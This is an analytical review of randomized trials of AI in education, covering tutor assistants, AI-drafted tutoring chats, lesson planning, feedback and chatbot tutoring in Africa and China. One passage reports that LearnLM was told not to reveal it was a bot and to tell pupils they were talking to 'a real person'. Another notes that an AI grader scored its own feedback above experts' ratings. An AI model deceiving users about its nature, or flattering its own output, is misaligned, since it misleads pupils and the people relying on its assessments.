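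Weaker tutors benefited most. The pass rate rose from 56% to 65% for pupils of the tutors the tutoring company had rated lowest, and from 61% to 68% for pupils of the least experienced tutors. With the tool, pupils of the lowest-rated tutors did at least as well as pupils of the highest-rated tutors without it.

Tutors did not use the AI tool much, clicking on it just over 2,000 times in 2,014 sessions, an average of about once a session. Wang and colleagues estimate that pass rates rose by 14 points in the sessions where tutors used it, which implies that they used it in fewer than 30% of sessions. If tutors remembered good suggestions and reused them in other sessions, the 14-point estimate is too high.

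The researchers also classified the tutors' messages. Tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, and they gave less generic praise. Only about 3% of tutors' messages asked for an explanation, so the increase was about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly one extra request every six sessions. FutureEd's *Research Notes* mistakenly reports it as 10 percentage points. Such a small change may not account for the whole rise in pass rates. In interviews, tutors said they valued the tool's clear explanations of difficult ideas, although some suggestions were "too smart" for the pupils' grade.

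A school would probably not see the benefit in its test results. Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the tool by end-of-year mathematics scores, but pupils worked with whichever tutor was free, so most had some sessions with the tool and some without. They found no significant improvement in those scores. They roughly project that a full year with the tool might add 0.024 SD, less than a third of the second-year effect of assignment in Tennessee.

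Still, the researchers estimate that the tool costs only about $20 per tutor per year, which is less than $1 per pupil for a tutor with 24 pupils. Tutors rarely used it, so heavier use would cost more.

Tutor CoPilot does not let a tutor take on more pupils, so any saving would have to come from spending less on training or from hiring less experienced tutors. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that coaching costs at least $4,800 per teacher per year, but they did not compare the tool with coaching.

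### Checking what the AI drafts

AI can also write all of the tutor's messages while the tutor checks each one. Google and Eedi, a British company with a mathematics platform that schools use in lessons, tested this in May and June 2025. Eedi's questions are multiple-choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a particular mistake. For example, if a question asks for the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2, the answer is 16, but a pupil who forgets that subtracting a negative number means adding will get 0.

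When the pupil chooses 0, the software sends the question, the answer and an explanation of the likely mistake to LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google trained for teaching. LearnLM drafts a short reply, such as "What is −4 times −2?" A tutor reads the draft and sends it, edits it or writes something else. The pupil answers, and LearnLM drafts the next message. After about eight such turns, the pupil tries the original question again.

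The trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get pre-written hints after a mistake and 74 to get a live chat. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether the tutor worked alone or checked LearnLM's drafts. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs.

Tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing one or two characters, often to delete an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

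| Share of pupils who answered correctly | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | AI drafts, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic attracted the most attention, but it is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from a 1.4-point lead for human tutors to a 12.4-point lead for LearnLM. Given their assumptions, the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better.

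The true uncertainty is probably greater. The comparison uses 704 chats, but these came from at most 74 pupils, and one pupil's chats are likely to resemble each other. The analysis adjusted for how well each pupil had done before the trial, but this only partly corrects the problem. A chat also counted only if the pupil reached the next topic the same day, which happened after 75% of chats with a human tutor and 70% of those with LearnLM. If slower pupils ran out of time, the result slightly overstates how well LearnLM did.

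The trial also measured only a very short-term outcome, the answer to one multiple-choice question later in the same session. Pupils switched between the two kinds of chat throughout, so the trial could not show whether either would have raised their end-of-year scores.

According to Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, its behavioural scientist Bibi Groot suspects that the human tutors found and fixed the mistake as fast as they could, while LearnLM asked pupils to find it themselves. This is a plausible explanation for LearnLM's lead. If so, tutors could get the same benefit by changing how they teach. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had picked up new ideas from LearnLM's drafts, which would have narrowed the gap between the two kinds of chat.

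Google and Eedi had an interest in the result, and their staff designed and analysed the trial. The platform marked the answers automatically, which leaves little room for bias in the marks, but the staff chose which results to emphasize. LearnLM and the human tutors were nearly level on the trial's other two outcomes. Eedi nevertheless announced that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support. Groot has since been more careful, describing the trial as a small first study that does not prove AI tutoring works.

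Pupils probably believed they were talking to a person. The researchers had told them that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat. LearnLM had instructions not to reveal that it was a bot, including a sample reply that reminded rude pupils they were speaking to "a real person". A person did read every message, so this was not entirely false. Pupils may try harder for someone they think is human, so a school that tells them plainly that AI is writing the messages might get weaker results.

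Tutors in the trial changed about two of the eight drafts in a typical chat, so it did not test whether AI can teach reliably on its own, although FutureEd takes it as a sign that AI can. Tutors most often made changes because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood, and they wanted to end the chat before the pupil got frustrated. The evidence on AI working alone is mixed. StudentBench found that AI came close to human tutors in an hour of test preparation, while Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI taught mathematics less effectively than one-to-one human tuition.

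### Eedi's second trial

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in spring 2026 that fixes several of these weaknesses. Each pupil stayed with one kind of help for the whole trial, and the main outcome is STAR Maths, a standardized test from another company. The plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) has four groups:

| What pupils get after a wrong answer | Planned number of pupils |
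|---|---|
| Ready-made explanations and practice, with no chat | 225 |
| AI drafts, checked by a tutor; the AI knows the question, the wrong answer and the likely mistake | 375 |
| AI drafts, checked by a tutor; the AI also knows the pupil's past results, earlier mistakes and place in the curriculum | 375 |
| A human tutor without AI | 225 |

Eedi said in *Launched* that 1,525 pupils in ten schools were taking part and that it would share the results in summer 2026. It later gave September as the date. No results for any of the four groups had appeared by early December. Groot predicted that the ready-made material would come last and that the human tutors would roughly tie with the AI that knew less about the pupil. Groot also predicted, though more as a hope than a forecast, that the AI that knew more about the pupil would do best.

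The trial's results will leave some questions open. With the planned numbers, it had only a 59% chance of detecting a 0.1 SD difference between the two AI groups, so it could easily miss a benefit that would matter to schools. Eedi says an independent team is doing the analysis, although the registered lead investigator works for Eedi. A tutor checks every message in both AI groups, so the trial cannot show what would happen without the tutor.

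### How many pupils one tutor can serve

A tutor who checks drafts can handle more chats at once than one who has to write every message. After the first trial, the researchers tested how many more. Six tutors did their usual job while six others pretended to be pupils and started a new chat every minute. They stopped when the tutor pressed a help button or left someone waiting for more than a minute.

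| | Tutor alone | Tutor checking AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Chats at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average length of a chat | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per chat | £0.997 | £0.861 |

A tutor who averages 3.5 chats at once, each lasting 5.1 minutes, completes 3.5 × 60 / 5.1 = 41.2 chats an hour. At £35.29 an hour, which the researchers took as the going rate for online tutors in Britain, each chat costs about 86p in tutor pay, plus less than half a penny for the language model.

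The tutor handles about 50% more chats at once but only 16% more per hour, because each chat takes longer, so each chat costs only 14% less. The chats may take longer partly because LearnLM tends to prolong them. If so, a newer model that is better at ending them at the right point would save more. If checked chats were as short as the others and tutors could still handle 3.5 at once, they would complete 54 an hour, and each would cost about a third less than a chat with a tutor working alone.

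The work would also be intense. At 41 chats an hour and eight messages a chat, a tutor would have to approve a message every 11 seconds. At the trial's error rate, about one draft in 700 would contain a factual mistake, so the tutor would see one roughly every two hours and might well miss it.

These figures are a rough guide at best, because they come from a handful of adults at the point of being overwhelmed, and a tutor could not work at that pace all day. The classroom trial did not measure the ratio, because tutors switched between the two jobs within the same hour. Nobody has measured how much pupils learn when a tutor has three or four chats open.

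The trial allows a rough estimate of how many pupils a tutor could cover. The 74 pupils in the tutoring group used Eedi for about an hour a week and had 971 chats that started automatically over seven weeks, or about 1.9 per pupil per lesson. At that rate, a tutor handling 41 chats an hour could cover about 22 pupils, compared with 19 for a tutor working alone. Pupils do not get stuck at evenly spaced intervals, so the real numbers would be lower. A tutor who has to approve every message can therefore cover about one class at a time, with each pupil getting around ten minutes of chat per lesson. Saga's tutors had four students at a time, but each student worked with the tutor for two or three full periods a week.

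Much larger savings would require tutors to stop checking every message, since their pay is more than 99% of the cost of a checked chat. LearnLM's subscription includes the supervising tutors, so its price has to cover their pay, although FutureEd writes that this pricing removes the cost of human labour for districts.

Eedi plans to stop checking every message. The AI would run each chat by itself, and the software would alert a tutor when one went off track. If tutors took over one chat in ten, and each of those took as much of their time as an ordinary chat does now, the average cost would fall to about 10p. One in ten is a guess, and the true figure would depend on how often the AI goes wrong and how reliably the software detects this.

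Another Eedi trial, planned for the 2026–27 school year, comes closer to testing this. It is due to involve about 5,900 pupils in 236 classes, according to *Bridging the Gap*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials on poverty. Under the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, also titled *Bridging the Gap*, the AI starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins only on request. Pupils would therefore largely decide when to call for help, and many of those in Tennessee rarely did.

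## AI that plans, marks and answers questions for teachers

Schools employ far more classroom teachers than tutors, and teachers do more than half of their work outside lessons. Software that took over much of that work could free more adult time than any tool for tutors.

### A teacher's week

Teachers in England worked an average of 46.9 hours a week in 2025, according to the *WLTL Wave 4 research report* on the government's Working Lives of Teachers and Leaders survey. They taught for 21.9 of those hours, which leaves 25 for everything else. Secondary teachers taught less than primary teachers (20.4 hours against 23.5). More teachers thought they spent too much time than too little on each kind of non-teaching work, especially general administration.

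How the 25 hours divide up is less certain. TNTP's *Teacher Time Use* (2025), a review of surveys by an American education non-profit, puts planning and preparation at roughly 20% of working time, which would be about nine hours of the English week. But English primary teachers who kept planning diaries for a trial in late 2025 recorded only 3.3 hours. The surveys and the diaries probably counted different things as planning, so the split below is rough.

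| Part of the week | Hours | What AI can do | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching in the classroom | 22 | Set practice and answer questions for pupils on screens | Explaining, supervising, keeping order |
| Planning lessons and making resources | 3 to 9 | Draft plans, questions and worksheets | Checking them and adapting them to the class |
| Marking, paperwork, meetings, parents, pupils' welfare | 16 to 22 | Draft comments, reports and letters | Meetings, difficult conversations, responsibility for the marks |

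AI is most useful for work that produces a document, which can take up a lot of teachers' time in some countries. Australian teachers spend 18.1 hours a week on planning, marking and working with colleagues, according to OECD figures in Pearls and Irritations' *Overworked, overburdened, and burning out*. Some of them answered the survey just before national tests, when they may have been busier than usual.

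Teachers in England worked 49.4 hours a week in 2023 and 46.9 in 2025, while AI was spreading through schools. AI should not get much credit for this fall, because hours fell about twice as far between 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The decline also seems to have stopped. *Teacher and leader workload rates remain high* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that workload was stable in the latest survey.

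### How much planning time AI saves

The best evidence on teachers' time concerns lesson planning. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-week trial in summer 2024 with 259 science teachers at 68 English schools. The researchers randomized whole schools, which kept colleagues who share lesson plans in the same group. According to Schools Week, 129 teachers in 34 schools got ChatGPT and a guide to using it for their Year 7 and 8 lessons (ages 11 to 13). The other teachers agreed to prepare those lessons without generative AI.

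In the second half of the trial, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons and the others spent 81.5 minutes, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. An expert panel compared samples of the two groups' resources without knowing how teachers had made them and found no evidence of a difference in quality. The saving is less than 1% of a teacher's working week, but these lessons were only part of most teachers' timetables.

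A second trial tested Aila, an AI lesson planner, with primary teachers planning lessons in every subject. Aila comes from Oak National Academy, a government body that publishes lesson materials. The teacher picks a year group, subject and topic, Aila suggests a learning objective and activities, and the teacher refines the plan. The trial involved 464 teachers of children aged 7 to 11 in autumn 2025, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*. The foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, paid for both studies. Teachers in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on planning, 49 minutes less than the comparison group, who could use any other AI tool. The Aila group's resources were no worse than the comparison group's.

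Both results have the Education Endowment Foundation's "high" rating for reliability, but the savings look too large for the amount of AI that teachers used. The foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* found that teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, yet their total planning time was 24% lower. Even if Aila had eliminated all the planning for those lessons, a 24% saving would require that they normally take more than three times as long to plan as an average lesson. The mismatch is smaller in the ChatGPT trial, where teachers used ChatGPT for about a third of lessons, usually for a single activity in each, and still saved 31% of their time.

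Some of this may be real. Teachers mostly adapt old lessons, and Aila is designed for planning from scratch, which takes much longer. Teachers who used Aila more also saved more time. But both trials took their times from teachers' own diaries, as Tes notes of the ChatGPT trial, and everyone knew which group they were in. Teachers who expect AI to save time may record less time than they spent, so the true savings could well be smaller than 25 and 49 minutes.

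Teachers' direct estimates of the time they save are much less reliable than these diaries. Booth reports in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant* that when Oak launched Aila, it said about 60 teachers had estimated that it saved them around three and a half hours a week. That is four times the saving in the trial, and more than the comparison group spent on all their planning.

Teachers report more modest benefits when the question is vaguer. In June 2026 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,033 teachers for BETT, a British trade show for educational technology. Half said AI had cut their workload and one in ten said it had increased it, but only a third said it had cut their hours (Kenney, 2026, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*). The gap suggests that some teachers fill the time they save with other work.

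In both English trials, teachers used the tools less as the weeks went by. Fewer than one in five teachers in the Aila group thought Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning, and many preferred other AI tools.

### Lessons made with AI

The English trials compared planning time and the quality of resources, but students may still learn little from a worksheet that a panel rates highly. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend on lesson planning*, the next trial in the series will add observations of some lessons. It will test guidance on Microsoft Copilot in English colleges from February to May 2027.

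A trial in Türkiye measured the effect on students directly. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a chain of private schools an AI assistant for ten weeks in spring 2025, and reported the results in a June 2026 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which the researchers had adapted to the national curriculum. The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 middle and high schools, according to Kirschner in *Efficient ≠ Good*.

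In about two-thirds of their conversations with the assistant, teachers asked for materials such as lecture notes, exercises and exams. They rarely asked about students' misconceptions or how to adapt a lesson for different students. The median conversation had just two prompts, so most teachers accepted roughly what the assistant gave them.

Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 SD lower, and the difference was larger when the teacher had used AI heavily before the trial.

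Average exam results did not change, but among students of weaker teachers, exam scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD. The fall in scores is larger than the gain from assignment to Khan Academy in the second year of the Tennessee trial. Students of stronger teachers suffered no clear harm. An outside body ran the exams, so stricter marking by some teachers cannot explain the lower scores.

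Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier Turkish trial of students' own chatbot use, offers two explanations. One is that teachers lose their personal voice when they use generated material. "If everything is very uniform, it just becomes a bit more boring," he says in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. The other is that some teachers leave the thinking to the AI. Teachers who print ten generated fractions problems don't have to consider which mistakes the class will make, as they would if they wrote the problems themselves. Strong teachers may rewrite the output, while weaker teachers use it as it is.

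Both explanations are plausible, but the trial cannot confirm them because, according to Barshay, the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the materials. Sungu and colleagues also describe a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on another's behalf but has different incentives. Here the teacher, who acts on the students' behalf, saves effort by giving them a duller lesson.

Teachers in the control group could use any other AI tool, which complicates the result. Sungu thinks the trial may therefore understate the harm, since some of the control group's lessons probably used AI too. Another possible explanation is that the assistant being tested was worse than the tools teachers would otherwise have chosen. That would fit the larger fall in motivation among students whose teachers were heavy AI users, since those teachers were the most likely to be swapping one tool for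 another.

The finding about weaker teachers also calls for caution. The researchers identified these teachers by their students' marks before the trial, but a teacher can have low-scoring students without being a bad teacher. The harm might instead be to weaker students, who may depend more on a well-made lesson. Results for part of a sample are more prone to chance than results for the whole. And many students scored so highly that the exams could not easily have detected an improvement. Pedro (2026) mentions this limit in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, noting the high scores in both groups.

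Still, this is a randomized trial in real schools, and its result is a warning for anyone who wants to use AI to make up for weak teaching. In the Aila trial, the teachers who benefited most were new to the job or unsure of their subject. If they resemble the weaker teachers in Türkiye, AI saves the most time for the teachers most likely to misuse it. With Tutor CoPilot, by contrast, pupils of the lowest-rated tutors gained the most. This may be because it offered tutors a choice of replies to one pupil's mistake, so they still had to think about the pupil.

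### Feedback and marking

A teacher who spends ten minutes on each of 30 essays needs five hours to mark one class's work, and pupils may get it back a week after they have stopped thinking about it. A language model can comment on a draft in seconds. Many drafts would realistically get no feedback otherwise, so AI could help students even if it saves teachers no time.

Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, review several randomized trials of AI feedback. Four of them gave students feedback and then tested what they could do without it:

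| Students | Comparison group got | With AI feedback | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 257 programming students | Standard error messages | Higher scores, less time stuck | Almost no difference |
| 248 programming students | Standard error messages and test results | Less frustration and confusion | Finished in 27 minutes instead of 33, with similar scores |
| 459 tenth graders writing essays in English, a foreign language | An instruction to revise | Revised essays 0.19 SD better | A new essay 0.13 SD better, not statistically significant |
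| 269 trainee teachers | The same expert-written feedback for everyone | Not compared | Better-argued judgements, but no more accurate ones |

Zhou and colleagues' trial with 257 students is the most direct test of whether gains last. They turned the feedback on for the first half of each module and off for the second half, and nearly all of the benefits disappeared once it was off. The feedback seems to have helped students get past an error without teaching them much about how to handle the next one.

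The gain of 0.13 SD in the essay trial, by Meyer and colleagues, is not much smaller than the 0.19 SD gain in revision, and the trial was too small to distinguish it from either that gain or zero. In Pankiewicz and Baker's trial with 248 students, students also kept some of their gain in speed. So AI feedback reliably improves the work students receive it on, and may leave a small benefit afterwards. None of the four trials compared it with feedback that a teacher had written for each student.

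Chen and colleagues compared the quality of comments written by OpenAI's o1 model and by nine university teaching assistants. The comments were on 90 answers in which programming students explained in plain English what a piece of code did. The model wrote one comment on each answer, and the assistants wrote 270 in total. A good comment had to recognize what was right, point out a flaw, suggest a next step, avoid giving away the answer and use a suitable tone. The best comment on an answer often came from an assistant, but the model's comments were better on average. The average matters more to most students because they can't choose their teaching assistant.

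Chen and colleagues also had a language model score the comments, and it gave its own higher scores than the human experts did. A company that uses AI to grade its own AI feedback will therefore tend to report flattering results.

Marking is harder, because the model has to reach the right verdict as well as write something helpful. In one study in the review, GPT-4 was more useful for adding comments than for replacing the instructor's judgement. GPT-4 and instructors assessed 103 postgraduate project proposals. They mostly agreed on whether a topic was appropriate but often disagreed on other aspects, such as novelty. However, a human assessor approved of 90% of the comments GPT-4 made on points the instructor had not mentioned.

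Most of the studies in the review used models that are now very old. In one, half of GPT-3.5's explanations of programming errors contained a false statement. Current models should do much better, but a teacher who is responsible for the marks still has to find the remaining mistakes. Instructors in another study thought about 70% of GPT-3.5's comments on physics answers needed little or no editing, but they had to read all the comments to know which ones.

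### Assistants that answer students' questions

Universities were using software to answer students' questions well before ChatGPT. Georgia Tech introduced Jill Watson in 2016 to answer routine questions on the forum of an online course in artificial intelligence. In 2023, Harvard's introductory programming course, CS50, added a chatbot that explains code and helps students find their mistakes without writing the solution for them.

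To answer a question about a deadline, the software only has to find the date in the course documents, and staff can easily check the answer. But a student given the wrong deadline could lose all the marks for an assignment. Help with a program is closer to the feedback in the trials above, which got students past their errors faster but taught them little that lasted.

The effect on staff hours depends on how much checking the answers need and how many questions students ask. Suppose students on a large course ask 1,000 questions a term and staff take four minutes to answer each, or 67 hours. Now suppose an AI assistant drafts every answer, and staff spend a minute checking each draft and rewrite one in ten from scratch. The work would then take 23 hours. If the quick replies encouraged students to ask twice as many questions, it would take 47 hours, so students would get more help but the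 university would save only 20 hours.

An assistant also saves nothing on questions that students don't bring to it, and few students at the University of Maryland ever opened theirs.

### What becomes of the saved hours

Even if AI reliably saves teachers time, it does not automatically save a school money. A teacher who spends 49 fewer minutes a week planning lessons still has the same salary and the same pupils, so the cost per pupil does not change.

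Much of the time AI saves teachers is outside their paid hours. TNTP found that American teachers' contracts require just under 40 hours a week on average, and that most surveys put their actual hours well above that. If a teacher stops planning at nine in the evening instead of ten, the school's wage bill stays the same.

To cut spending with the time saved, a school would have to give each teacher more classes or more pupils. The 49 minutes saved in the Aila trial are 1.7% of an English teacher's 46.9-hour week. If every teacher saved that much and used it to take on extra classes, including the planning and marking, a school with 58 teachers could manage with 57. With teaching staff at 52% of spending, the school would save about 0.9% of its budget. A school with 15 teachers would not save enough time to cut a whole post, though it might cut some part-time hours. It could instead make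 classes larger, but the time saved would only allow for about half a pupil more in a class of 30.

Teachers would also have to give up all the time they saved, and in practice they keep it. Roy and colleagues report that teachers in the ChatGPT trial mostly said they used the time for other planning and teaching tasks or to reduce their overall workload. Using it for planning and teaching could help pupils if the extra preparation is good.

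More rest for teachers could save a school money if it makes them more likely to stay, because the school would spend less on replacing them. There is little sign of this so far. Chantler-Hicks reports that the share of teachers and leaders in England considering leaving the profession was about the same in 2026 as in 2025.

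## AI tutoring where teachers are scarce

In the English and American trials, AI mostly added to what trained teachers were already doing. In a poor or remote area, a pupil may share a teacher with 60 others, or have a teacher who is often absent. An AI tutor could help such a pupil even if it were much worse than a good human tutor, because the pupil might otherwise get no individual help. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Effective and Scalable Math Support* that fewer than 15% of students in Africa reach a minimum standard in mathematics by the end of middle school.

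Computers sell at roughly world prices, so they also take a far larger share of the budget in a poor school, where wages are low, than in a rich one. If a teacher earns $2,400 a year and has 60 pupils, the teacher costs $40 per pupil, and a technology programme that costs another $40 per pupil would double the cost of teaching them. American public schools spend about $13,500 per pupil on staff, so the same programme would add 0.3% to that.

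Poor internet access is a further obstacle. Fewer than 20% of West Africans have a home computer and a reliable internet connection, according to Henkel and colleagues, but around 90% own a mobile phone and live within reach of a 3G signal. Some developers therefore build their tools on WhatsApp. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023), about a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone, explains that WhatsApp works better on a weak network and uses less data than a separate app or a website.

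### Six weeks after school in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on one of the first randomized trials of a chatbot in African schools, which the World Bank ran. The researchers chose nine public secondary schools in Benin City, in Edo State, because they had computer labs. Just over half of the eligible pupils, who were typically 15, volunteered. A lottery gave 657 of them a place and put 671 in the comparison group, which got nothing extra.

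Pupils with a place could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school in June and July 2024. About 30 came at a time and shared computers in pairs. The teacher introduced a topic from the English curriculum and gave the pupils a prepared prompt for Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot then running on GPT-4. The prompt instructed Copilot to act as a tutor instead of just supplying answers. The pairs worked with the chatbot while the teacher walked round and kept them on task. Teachers had three days' training for this role and did not teach the topic themselves. Despite power cuts and lost connections, pupils attended 72% of the sessions on average, or about 13 hours.

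Everyone then took a supervised test on paper:

| Test | Effect of assignment |
|---|---|
| English topics from the curriculum | 0.24 SD |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 SD |
| Digital skills | 0.14 SD (not significant at the usual level) |
| All three combined | 0.31 SD |
| The schools' own final English exam | 0.21 SD |

The result on the schools' own exam is the most valuable because that exam was not written for the trial and covered more than the sessions did. The combined result of 0.31 SD is the least useful to a school because it includes questions on facts about AI, which the comparison group had no lessons on.

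Half of the comparison group and more than a third of the pupils with a place missed the final test. De Simone and colleagues calculated how far this could have distorted the results, and the effect on English stayed between 0.20 and 0.24 SD. But the effect on exam scores fell from 0.21 to 0.13 SD when they gave more weight to the kinds of pupil most likely to be missing.

The result also depends heavily on one school. Without it, the combined effect drops from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise without systematically lowering it. The school had a third of the pupils with a place, so the effect there must have been around 0.6 SD, about four times the average elsewhere. The school may have had unusually good teachers in the lab, or the difference may be chance.

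### A year and a half of schooling in 13 hours

De Simone and colleagues equate the gain in English, 0.24 SD, with 1.5 years of ordinary schooling in Nigeria, and the combined gain with two years. This implies that they assume a pupil gains only about 0.16 SD in a normal year. Because that yearly gain is so small, any successful programme looks very large when its effect is converted into years of schooling.

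The conversion has the same flaw as the one for the Python course in Taipei, because it applies a benchmark for broad skills to topics that pupils have just studied. The two-year figure is weaker still, because it counts knowledge of AI as ordinary schooling. On the schools' own exam, the same method gives about 1.3 years, or 0.8 with the lower estimate. Pupils also took these tests within about a day of the last session, so nobody knows how much they remembered a term later. A safer claim is that the programme would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile in English.

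The projection for a full year deserves even less weight. De Simone and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.031 SD per session attended and multiply it by up to 72 sessions, which gives 2.2 SD, slightly more than Bloom claimed for human tutors. They found no sign of the gains tailing off, but their data covered only twelve sessions. *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning* (2023) describes a trial that directly tested whether gains tail off. About 6,000 third graders in Russia used practice software for 45 minutes a week, 90 minutes a week or not at all, and the second 45 minutes added less than the first.

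### The chatbot or the extra time

Pupils in Benin City got 13 more hours of English than the comparison group, working in pairs from a lesson plan with a teacher in the room. Some of them might have learned from those hours using a textbook instead of the chatbot. In the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, members of the team write that they "cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone", but they believe it played a central part, because other tutoring programmes in the region achieved less with more teaching time.

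That argument is reasonable, but older software has produced similar gains. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that used practice software with no language model and raised scores by 0.23 SD in Hindi and 0.37 SD in mathematics. The programme lasted four and a half months, three times as long as the Nigerian one, and also combined software with extra time.

A trial in Sierra Leone tested AI tutoring without adding lesson time. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools, from October to December 2025. Google and its partner, Fab AI, randomly chose half of the classes in each school and grade to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons. In those lessons, the teacher set the objective, pairs of pupils worked towards it on a shared device with Gemini's Guided Learning feature, and the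 class then discussed what they had found. The other classes had four ordinary lessons a week. Their teachers got the same training, so training cannot explain a difference between the groups.

Assignment raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google designed the trial and makes the product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

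The gain works out at 0.016 SD for each hour of use, more than twice the rate for Khan Academy in Tennessee. It is almost the same as the rate in Nigeria, where an hour of attendance raised English scores by about 0.017 SD. The subjects and tests were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that extra time was not the only cause of the gain in Nigeria. The Sierra Leone trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the devices, work in pairs and more structured lessons that came with it, because no group had those without the AI.

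Google had expected about 5% of pupils, the usual share, to complete the full 12 hours, but 69% did. Only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get answers. Teachers probably contributed a lot to both results by scheduling the sessions and writing the opening questions.

The pupils who most needed help gained the least from the tutoring. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each SD increase in a pupil's starting score, so a pupil one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD and a pupil one SD below average about 0.06 SD. In Nigeria, too, stronger and better-off pupils gained more, and De Simone and colleagues heard that some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before. Google suspects that weak reading is part of the problem. Children who read badly struggle to use a tutor that works by typed conversation, and schools with too few teachers have many such children.

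### A mathematics tutor on WhatsApp

Rori, a mathematics tutor from the school network Rising Academies, needs only a basic smartphone. It offers more than 500 very short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. A pupil who gets a question wrong sees a hint and then a worked solution. Rori uses language models to interpret what pupils type and to chat with them about their goals, but most of the teaching follows a fixed curriculum, much like older practice software.

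Henkel and colleagues tested Rori in 11 Rising Academies schools in Ghana between February and August 2023. They randomly assigned five schools to use Rori and six to a comparison group. In the Rori schools, pupils in grades 3 to 8 borrowed a phone for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall. They worked alone, with a teacher there to fix technical problems. Their average score on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 in the comparison schools. Henkel and colleagues report an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, roughly an extra year of learning.

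The researchers call the study preliminary, and it should carry less weight than the larger trials. Only 11 schools were randomly assigned, but the researchers analysed the 477 pupils as if each had been assigned separately. Pupils in the same school tend to make similar progress, for instance because they share a good head teacher. If differences between schools accounted for a tenth of the variation in progress, the margin of error would more than double, and the result would be only borderline significant.

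The Rori schools also lost more pupils before the final test, 30% against 20%, and those who left had started with lower scores. Henkel and colleagues argue that this does not matter because they measured each pupil's improvement, but it would matter if the missing pupils, many of whom attended irregularly, would also have improved less.

The "extra year" compares Rori's effect with the comparison group's progress on the same test, which is a better method than the World Bank's. However, the test covered skills from grades 3 to 5 for everyone, and an eighth grader's ordinary lessons have moved past those skills, so the comparison group's progress understates what a year of school teaches. Rori pupils also got an extra hour of mathematics a week, so, as in the Nigerian trial, it is hard to separate the tutor's effect from that of the extra time.

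### No gain in rural China

*Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, *Economics of Education Review*, December 2026) reports by far the largest of these trials. The trial randomly assigned 315 rural primary school classes, with 8,647 pupils, to practice software that used AI to tailor exercises to each child, to similar software that did not, or to other educational activities. The AI version did not significantly improve achievement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but trivial gains. For pupils in the middle third of the class, it may even have been worse than the non-AI version.

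The trial tested older technology than its publication date suggests. According to its registry entry, *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech* (Loyalka, 2021), pupils used the software from April to June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The software was an adaptive practice program, not an AI tutor, so the trial is not evidence that pupils fail to learn from conversations with a modern model.

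It is also good evidence that matching exercises to each pupil does not automatically help, although matching did help beginners in the Taipei programming course. The benefit of the software disappeared when the comparison group had other educational activities to do instead of nothing. This is a reason to be wary of every trial in which one group gets both software and extra learning time and the other gets neither.

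A newer Chinese trial, described in the registry entry *Learning with Machines* (Chen, 2026), makes the fairer comparison with a modern chatbot. In eight rural middle schools, 880 ninth graders had the same evening study period in the weeks before the high school entrance exam. The researchers randomly assigned 410 of them to a structured two-hour session with Doubao, one of the chatbots that students elsewhere in China used to do their homework. The number of places depended on how many tablets the researchers could afford. The other students studied alone, with a teacher there to answer questions. The Doubao group also had research assistants watching and small gifts for finishing each session, so any gain could not be credited to the chatbot alone. The entry, last updated in July 2026, gives no results.

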